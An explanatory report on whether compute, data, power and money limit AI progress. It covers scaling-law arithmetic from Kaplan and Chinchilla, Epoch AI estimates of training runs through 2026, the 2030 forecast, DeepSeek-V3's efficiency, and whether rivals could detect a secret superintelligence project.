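# Compute, data, energy and capital as limits on AI progress, and whether their growth can be hidden

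## The claim, the units and the arithmetic of scale

The most capable AI systems of the 2020s are large neural networks, programs that hold billions of adjustable numbers and learn from examples. Developers have improved them largely by using more of four inputs: computing power ("compute"), data, electricity and money. Many people conclude from this that AI can advance no faster than its inputs grow, and that no company or government could get far ahead in secret because others would notice the build-up.

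These conclusions rest on three propositions: large gains in ability need much larger inputs, those inputs can grow only at a limited speed, and outsiders can see them grow. Each could be true even if the others were false. Inputs could be enormous and slow to assemble but go unnoticed if they were spread across many ordinary-looking sites. They could also be visible but matter less every year if better methods kept reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

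### Who relies on visibility

The visibility of large AI projects matters most in writing about international security. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against an American race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. If such a system gave its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished. A state could avoid that danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it kept the project secret, or if the rivals expected to win. Katzke and Futerman reject secrecy as "likely impossible given the scale required" and list energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers' activity as things a rival could monitor. The treaty they propose instead also depends on this visibility. States could see large data centres being built, so they could check each other's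 compliance, and even very imperfect checks could be enough because both sides would lose so much by racing.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of deterrence that depends on AI projects being visible. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each great power expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance through AI. A saboteur has to know the target, so the scheme begins with espionage. They describe a government project in the American desert as "easily observed by satellite" and think that satellite images would easily expose undeclared data centres, but they give no detection rate for either claim. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points to replies with differing views from David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and from Michael Mazarr.

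*Superintelligence Strategy* makes two arguments that are in some tension. It argues against a voluntary halt on the grounds that nobody could verify one, so each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on. It also argues that deterrence can work because rivals can see enough of each other's work to stop it. Both arguments can perhaps hold, since spotting a huge construction site is easier than confirming that nothing forbidden happens inside an existing one, but a good deal depends on what the observer needs to know.

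Both papers also concede that their premise could stop being true. Katzke and Futerman note that control would become harder if developers could spread a training run over many sites, or if better algorithms made such runs much smaller. Hendrycks and colleagues say AI development could eventually need less centralization or less compute, though they think that is far off.

### Who could notice, and what they would learn

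Four kinds of observer matter here. Public researchers use satellite images, building permits and company filings, a practice known as open-source detection. Rival states have all of that, plus their own satellites and intelligence services. Regulators can demand records and enter buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that sellers of advanced chips apply for licences identifying the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer, and that officers visit to check that the chips are at the licensed location. Staff inside a project may not need images, and Katzke and Futerman list whistleblowing as one way to verify an agreement.

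These observers would learn different things. A satellite image can show a building, its cooling equipment and its grid connection, from which an analyst can estimate how much electricity the site could draw. It cannot show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, because engineers can switch the same chips between the two jobs without changing anything visible from above. An employee may know exactly what a training run is for but not how many other sites exist.

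Finding a data centre does not reveal its use, so a saboteur who knows only where it is may wreck the wrong building. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly to spare data centres that just run consumer services. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian work because it would need the largest data centres. That inference weakens as companies build sites of the same size for ordinary customers.

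### Training, FLOP and megawatts

Training produces a model from data. For a language model, software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is a number that is higher the less probability the network gave to the token that came next in the text. The training program then shifts each of the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. A training run repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

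The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. A total in FLOP measures the size of a training run, whereas FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rule of thumb that the field still uses for language models:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more operations. (Using a finished model needs only the forward pass, or about 2N operations per token.) The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text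 the model reads at once. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared the rule with a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found the fuller count between 1% lower and 10% higher. If a design sends each token through only part of the network, N should be the number of parameters used for that token.

DeepMind's Chinchilla, for example, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

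To turn a total like this into hardware, analysts count in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is an amount of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, a chip for AI work that came out in 2022 and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format common in training. No large run sustains that speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. A common assumption is that a run achieves 40% of it. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so one H100-equivalent delivers

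10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days.

Dividing the size of a run by this figure gives the number of chips. The table's power capacity figures are based on an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, because an H100 draws up to about 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling roughly double that.

| Size of training run | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Approximate power capacity |
|---|---|---|
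| 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP (Chinchilla) | 170 | 0.24 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. A run at 30% utilization instead of 40% needs a third more chips, and a run of 200 days instead of 100 needs half as many. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same megawatts can supply quite different amounts of compute depending on the hardware. The table still shows why the argument about secrecy depends on size. A run that set records in 2022 would now fit in a server room, while a run about 1,700 times larger needs as much electricity as a large town.

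### Two scaling laws

The belief that ability needs so much compute has historically rested on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, its data and its training compute. The two best known date from 2020 and 2022. Researchers have refined both since, but *Skaling* (2026) still treats them as the two main forms in the literature.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained many small models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the loss L fell along a power law in each input, provided that the other inputs were not holding the model back:

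L = (N₀/N)^0.076

L = (D₀/D)^0.095

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

The constants N₀, D₀ and C₀ depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens, so the important numbers are the exponents. All three exponents are small. Doubling the number of parameters, for instance, lowers the loss by only about 5%. Readers were impressed by the regularity of the results, since the compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude.

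The study also advised how to divide a fixed compute budget, C, between model size and data. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27, so most new compute should go into a bigger network, even though the exponent relating loss to data is larger than the one relating loss to model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that larger models learn more efficiently, needing fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Developers followed the advice, and several of the largest models of the next two years trained on roughly 300 billion tokens regardless of their size.

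Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a different formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because language is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on finite data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. All three estimation methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

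Hoffmann and colleagues tested this against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Their model, Chinchilla, used about the same compute on a network a quarter of the size and did better on nearly every test. Their results imply that developers need much more text as compute grows. With 100 times the compute, a developer would need about 10 times the data, compared with about 3.5 times under Kaplan's recommendation. They estimate that a trillion-parameter model would need about 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

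The episode also shows one way compute needs can fall without new hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures the saving by calculating the loss a Kaplan-style split would reach, then the compute a Chinchilla-style split needs to reach the same loss. The calculation gives a compute saving of about half when applied to Gopher's actual size and data with the corrected constants discussed below.

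### What it costs to halve the loss

Under Kaplan's law, loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.050, so halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Under Chinchilla's formula, if the developer divides the budget well, the part of the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power αβ/(α + β), which is about 0.154 with the fitted values. Halving that part takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times the compute.

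The figures of a million and 90 differ so much mainly because they refer to halving different quantities. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so its figure is for halving the whole loss. In Chinchilla's formula only the reducible part can shrink, so its figure is for halving that part. With Chinchilla's own size and data, the formula gives a loss of about 1.92, of which 1.69 is floor and 0.23 is reducible, so no amount of compute could halve the whole loss to 0.96. Ninety times the compute would lower it to about 1.81, a fall of 6%, while Kaplan's formula gives a fall of about 20% for the same increase. Chinchilla's fit therefore predicts less improvement at this scale, even though its figure for halving is much smaller.

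Kaplan and colleagues knew that their straight line had to bend eventually, because language has some irreducible uncertainty and their equations for compute and data contradicted each other if extended far enough. They guessed that the trend would break down at or before a loss of about 1.7, but warned that their estimates of the compute, model size and data at that point could be off by a factor of ten either way. That loss is close to Chinchilla's later estimate of the lowest possible loss, though the two studies used different texts and vocabularies, so the match may be partly luck.

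The remaining disagreement comes from method, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces most of it to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters of the embedding tables, which convert tokens into numbers. These are a tiny share of a large model's parameters but can be half of a very small one's, and the 2020 study used mostly small models. Pearce and Song took Chinchilla's formula, simulated models in Kaplan's size range and counted parameters Kaplan's way. The best model size then appeared to grow as compute to the power 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. The same corrections, together with the missing loss floor, explain most of the difference between the two studies' estimates of how fast loss falls with compute.

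Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to Kaplan's use of one fixed schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. Pearce and Song found in small experiments that the schedule had little effect. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) came close to Kaplan's result by copying the original batch size, learning-rate schedule and parameter count together.

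Chinchilla's published constants also needed correcting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the 2022 study's lead authors later confirmed. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the Chinchilla team had used 20. The new fit gives about 20. It also raises the compute exponent to 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of 90 times.

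Small changes in an exponent greatly change the estimated compute. Kaplan and colleagues also report a value of 0.057, from runs at a fixed batch size, which reduces the factor of a million to about 190,000. The form of the equation matters too. *Skaling* combines features of both laws, yet at the scale of frontier models its best ratio of tokens to parameters differs from Chinchilla's by as much as 100-fold. The laws are good evidence that returns to compute diminish steadily when methods stay the same, but they give unreliable estimates of how much compute a distant result will take.

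### Loss and useful ability

Loss doesn't directly measure what buyers want from a language model. A loss of 1.92 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token is about 15%, and a loss of 1.81 means it is about 16%. Whether this improvement is worth 90 times the compute depends on which tokens improved. The model already predicts many tokens with near certainty, while a few, such as the result of a calculation, may determine whether a whole answer is right.

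Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher gives a rough idea of how much benchmark scores improve when loss falls. Chinchilla's loss was about 4% lower on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, and its average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, was 67.6%, up from Gopher's 60.0%. Some of the improvement on Wikipedia may be spurious, because Chinchilla trained on four times as much text, which may have included more of the test material, as Hoffmann and colleagues note. Chinchilla also scored worse than Gopher on college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and moral scenarios, even though it was better at predicting mathematical text.

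Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like sudden changes in ability. Developers have since added stages of training that reward correct answers or completed tasks, which can make a model far more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A scaling law for loss does not predict how much compute such gains require.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare compute directly with benchmark scores rather than with loss. They report a correlation of over 95% and call compute the dominant factor in performance. Their chart runs from about 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so even if they are right, each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by a constant factor. The correlation is strong evidence that large runs and capable models have gone together, but weaker evidence that capable models require large runs. The biggest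 models also tend to be the newest, with better data and methods, and a correlation across models does not separate the effects of these improvements from the effect of compute.

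## Training runs from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and the forecast to 2030

Developers rarely publish how large their training runs were, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of better data and methods. OpenAI disclosed enough about GPT-3 in 2020 for readers to calculate the size of its training run, but disclosed nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Most of the available figures are estimates from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of several thousand AI models.

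### How outsiders estimate a training run

Of the three methods described in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the database, Epoch prefers counting operations, using C ≈ 6ND or a layer-by-layer version of it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (N) and trained on about 300 billion tokens (D), so its run took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP (C). If a developer keeps the model's size secret, analysts can multiply the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieve, which is typically 30–50% in large runs.

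Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, to try both methods. Its 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days, which at 40% utilization gives 4.0 × 10²⁵. The close match is partly luck, since 30% or 50% utilization would give 3.0 or 5.0 × 10²⁵. Errors of that size hardly matter when comparing models whose training compute differs tenfold.

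When the hardware is also secret, analysts can roughly estimate training compute from benchmark scores. They fit a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute they know, then read off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. While compiling a list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch does not use the method for models that reason at length before answering, because their scores may relate to training compute differently. The estimates also cannot be used as evidence that compute raises scores, because the method assumes that it does.

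| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Secondhand reports of hardware and duration |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Anthropic's comments on cost |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Benchmark scores, or a multiple of GPT-4 |
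| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Hardware, duration and xAI's statements |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 3's figures and xAI's statements |

Some of these estimates are much less certain than others. Epoch AI's *AI models* says that "confident" records should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. Epoch's guide lists GPT-4's as an example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, that label means GPT-4's training compute could be anywhere from 7 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice GPT-3's, to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Grok 4's.

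The Grok 4 figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP may also be inconsistent with the estimated chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million, but warns that the chip-hours come largely from vague public statements by xAI, the developer. At 40% utilization, that many chip-hours would deliver about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ would require 56% utilization, unless xAI did part of the work in a faster, less precise number format.

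### What the larger runs bought

GPT-4 used about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% (Hoffmann et al.) and GPT-4 scored 86.4% (OpenAI, *GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). Three years of better data and methods account for part of that gain.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by tmychow, makes a cleaner comparison for the next step up, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. It uses eight Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them all within eight months, so its methods had little time to improve and most of the difference in their scores should come from size. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, it did about as well as the trend across these models predicts, or slightly better. The result depends on that tenfold figure, which implies about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5, three times Epoch's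 benchmark-based estimate.

Grok 3 used about 22 times GPT-4's compute and was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Much smaller runs also produced competitive models. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in the same month, used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than a quarter of Grok 3's compute even at the top of the range. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the state-of-the-art models and notes that most such models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

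The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, shows the same break. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch puts GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from late 2024, at 142.3. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026, and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

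Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. It also reports that the top index score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Compute grows tenfold in about 17 months on that trend. At 6 points a year, the index rises 8 or 9 points in that time, including any contribution from better methods. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 but probably used less than ten times as much compute, so larger training runs alone cannot explain the gain.

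### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

Up to GPT-4, OpenAI multiplied training compute by about 100 with each whole-numbered GPT model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have used around 10²⁷ FLOP if that pattern had continued. Epoch thinks GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, and attributes this partly to how OpenAI divided the work.

Training begins with next-token prediction, a stage known as pre-training. In post-training, developers adjust the model to be useful, and since 2024 they have relied heavily on reinforcement learning to do so. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can easily check the answers.

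Before September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch estimates that new reasoning techniques let developers cut pre-training compute by a factor of roughly ten without losing performance. In its hypothetical example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, and the new techniques could produce an equally good model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch says the factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

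OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch argues that the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments and carefully built practice problems, both of which take longer with a larger model, and OpenAI was under pressure because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at programming. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

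Although the final run was smaller, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also found from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. Judging a developer's effort by the FLOP used to train its latest model therefore misses most of the hardware.

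### Reinforcement learning and compute spent on answers

A model that has learned to reason can also use more compute on each answer by writing out more intermediate steps. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, compares the return on this answer-time compute with the return on reinforcement learning. He took his evidence mainly from charts that OpenAI published with o1 and its successor o3.

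The o1 charts show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Increasing answer-time compute 100-fold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore added about half as many points, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times (100 × 100) as much of it. OpenAI's o3 chart fits this, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

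Ord then compares reinforcement learning and answer-time compute with pre-training. By earlier estimates, a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute, about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, improves a model as much as a 1,000-fold increase in answer-time compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as answer-time compute, the same improvement would take a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Ord calls this an educated guess. It relies on charts from a single company, a test on which scores cannot exceed 100%, and a conversion that other researchers made for different systems.

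Epoch is far more optimistic than Ord about early reinforcement learning. It says that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, whereas by Ord's ratio, matching the gain from tripling pre-training compute takes 27 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Both agree that the first gains took little extra compute, because reinforcement learning began as a small part of the total. If, as Ord supposes, OpenAI's tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between o1 and o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times pre-training compute, the total grew by only about 9%.

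This discount disappears once the two stages are the same size, because ten times as much reinforcement learning then makes the whole run 5.5 times as large. xAI seems to have reached that point first. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3, and Ord reads a chart from the Grok 4 launch as showing equal amounts for the two stages. An equal split fits poorly with Epoch's totals, because half of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is far less pre-training than Epoch's figure for Grok 3 suggests. One of the estimates may be wrong, or xAI's chart may have counted chip time rather than FLOP.

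Answer-time compute has a different drawback, which is that the developer must supply it every time someone uses the model. In one of Ord's examples, most of the improvement from turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model came from answers about 30 times as long. Hardware is becoming better suited to this work. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run models on multi-step tasks grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. The shift to answer-time compute matters to an observer because a project could train its model in a modest run and still need many chips for as long as it wanted the model's best work.

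### No firm estimates for the closed models of 2026

Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes none from 2026. In September 2026, Epoch still named Grok 4, by then 14 months old, as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing 5-fold a year, it would have reached about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by that month. Developers may have fallen behind the trend, or they may have completed larger runs without releasing enough detail for an estimate.

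*My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, informally estimates the compute of a training run on 200,000 H100s or their equivalent, drawing 300 megawatts. Three months at 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's peak speed, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the writer thinks is plausible for Anthropic's Mythos. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, gives the same figure for Mythos 5. The inputs are guesses about how much of a company's hardware went to one run, so the result shows how much compute a developer could have used rather than how much it did use.

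Hardware would have allowed runs of that size. Epoch estimates that the largest known AI data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilization, it could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in under three weeks. Outsiders knew roughly how powerful the biggest data centre was, but not how much compute developers had put into models that anyone could buy, even though those developers were not running covert projects.

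### Epoch's forecast for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI published a study of whether training compute could keep growing at about 4 times a year until 2030. The largest runs at the time used around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years of growth at that rate would multiply this figure by 4⁶, or about 4,100, and bring it to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI looked for physical obstacles that would make a run of that size infeasible.

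Epoch examined four possible obstacles: electric power, chip production, data and communication delay. For power and chips, it projected the supply in 2030, estimated what share one developer could get for a single run, and converted that into FLOP using assumptions about chip efficiency and run length, which could be two to nine months. Because nearly every input was uncertain, Epoch gave each one a range and ran a simulation that drew values from them. It linked some of the draws, so that futures with fast growth in chip production also tended to have fast growth in power.

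| Constraint | Estimated supply or limit | Largest run by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power, many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Communication delay | Time to pass data through the network's layers | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

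Power was the tightest constraint. Epoch started its estimate from Llama 3.1 405B, which required about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the work per watt, and runs to last 3 times as long, which together divide the power needed by 24. The run would still need about 200 times Llama's power, or about 6 gigawatts.

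Epoch expected US data centres to grow from about 40 GW of capacity to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one training run, giving that run about 8 GW. That is only slightly more than the 6 GW required, so a modest error in any of these estimates could leave the run short of power. Epoch noted that developers could build extra power plants if they planned three to five years ahead, but did not count on this.

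Chip supply was less of a constraint. A training run on trend would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch's middle projection was that about 100 million would be available for training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The limits on production were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the memory itself.

The estimate for data had the widest range, because nobody knows how much images and video can substitute for text. Epoch left out model-generated text, although it thought such text could help. Communication delay was a more distant limit. A training run has to process batches of data one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time no matter how many chips the developer adds.

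Taking all four constraints together, Epoch concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP were likely to be feasible by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4 in compute by about the same factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. The result matches the extrapolated trend because Epoch found no constraint that would clearly stop it before then. The chips would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch did not try to settle whether companies would pay for them, so the result is not a prediction that anyone will do such a run.

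### The forecast against late 2026

Known training runs were ahead of the forecast in 2025. If training compute had grown 4-fold a year from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024, it would have reached about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4, released that month, used nearly three times as much. At the forecast rate, compute would pass 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026. No confirmed run is that large, though informal guesses for Mythos would put it about on schedule.

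Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP takes a 400-fold increase over Grok 4. Spread over the five and a half years from Grok 4's release to the end of 2030, that is growth of about 3 times a year, slower than both the rate Epoch tested and the 5-fold annual trend since 2020. If nobody has trained a model with more compute than Grok 4, training compute would have to grow about 4.5 times a year over the four years left from late 2026. Starting from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, it would have to grow about 3.5 times a year.

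Supply has kept pace so far. Epoch assumed in 2024 that the number of AI chips made each year would grow by 30–100% and that each year's new chips would be 44% faster than the last year's, which implies that computing power would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. The measured rate since 2024 is 2.5 times a year. Far more capacity is still needed, since Colossus 2 alone, at 40% utilization, would need more than ten years to perform 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at an H100's 16-bit speed.

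### Slowdown or continuation

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" in progress from added compute. He reasons that developers could still scale up reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and about tenfold again because GPT-4.5 had shown that they could afford a run that large. New hardware would help too. After that, they would have to pay the full cost of scaling up either kind of training, and added compute might matter about half as much to progress as before.

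He adds that reinforcement learning helps mainly with tasks that companies care enough about to train on and whose answers a program can check. Scores on such tasks may therefore overstate progress elsewhere. Scores on benchmarks that ignore cost can also keep rising while each answer becomes more expensive. The Epoch index rose by 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. That shows no slowdown, though Ord had expected only a slight one in 2026.

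*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on LessWrong, points out that developers also get more from each dollar over time. If better algorithms are worth 3 times as much compute each year and better hardware multiplies that by 1.4, the same budget buys the equivalent of ten times as much compute every 1.6 years. Ord's argument is mostly about the cost of increasing raw compute, so it could be right even if models kept improving quickly because of these gains.

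Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that training compute has grown so regularly that the growth should be expected to continue unless someone identifies a specific reason for it to stop. It finds no decisive reason in compute, investment, data, hardware or energy, and expects the largest models of 2030 to use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time of writing. The chips for such a run would cost about $200 billion. Epoch thinks revenue could justify this, since the leading AI companies' sales had been tripling each year. It lists a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation and shortages of chips or power as the most likely causes of a slowdown.

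Epoch AI also sees limits that would begin to matter at about the time Ord expects a slowdown. It found that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. On this trend, they will last about nine months by around 2027. Runs longer than that make little economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so to keep compute growing as fast, developers would have to replace that contribution with more chips.

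Frontier developers have grown faster than the chip supply because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI warns that this advantage will run out as their share rises, and notes that world spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year.

According to figures in *AI in 2030*, a single frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it was under way, and total capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year. These figures imply that if the compute used per run grew 4-fold a year and runs stopped getting longer, one run would occupy about 40% of the world's capacity after five years. At 5-fold growth, it would need more than all of it. At 3-fold growth, roughly the rate needed to get from Grok 4 to Epoch's 2030 figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, it would need about 9%. Epoch's figure could therefore be reached even if the growth of the early 2020s does not return.

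## DeepSeek-V3, and how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

Limits on the size of the largest training run matter less if a developer can match a leading model with a much smaller run. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many standard tests. DeepSeek said it trained the model on 2,048 chips in less than two months for about $5.6 million.

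### The run and its stated cost

According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the 37 billion active parameters as N, C ≈ 6ND gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is about a twelfth of the compute behind Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, and about a 150th of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. The gap with Llama is similar in chip-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares Meta's 30.84 million H100-hours with DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, DeepSeek's cluster needed about 3 megawatts.

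*Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. The numbers are at least consistent with one another. DeepSeek published the finished network, so anyone can count its parameters, though outsiders cannot confirm the number of training tokens. If both figures are right, each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second during pre-training. That is 34% of an H100's 16-bit speed, which is ordinary for a large run.

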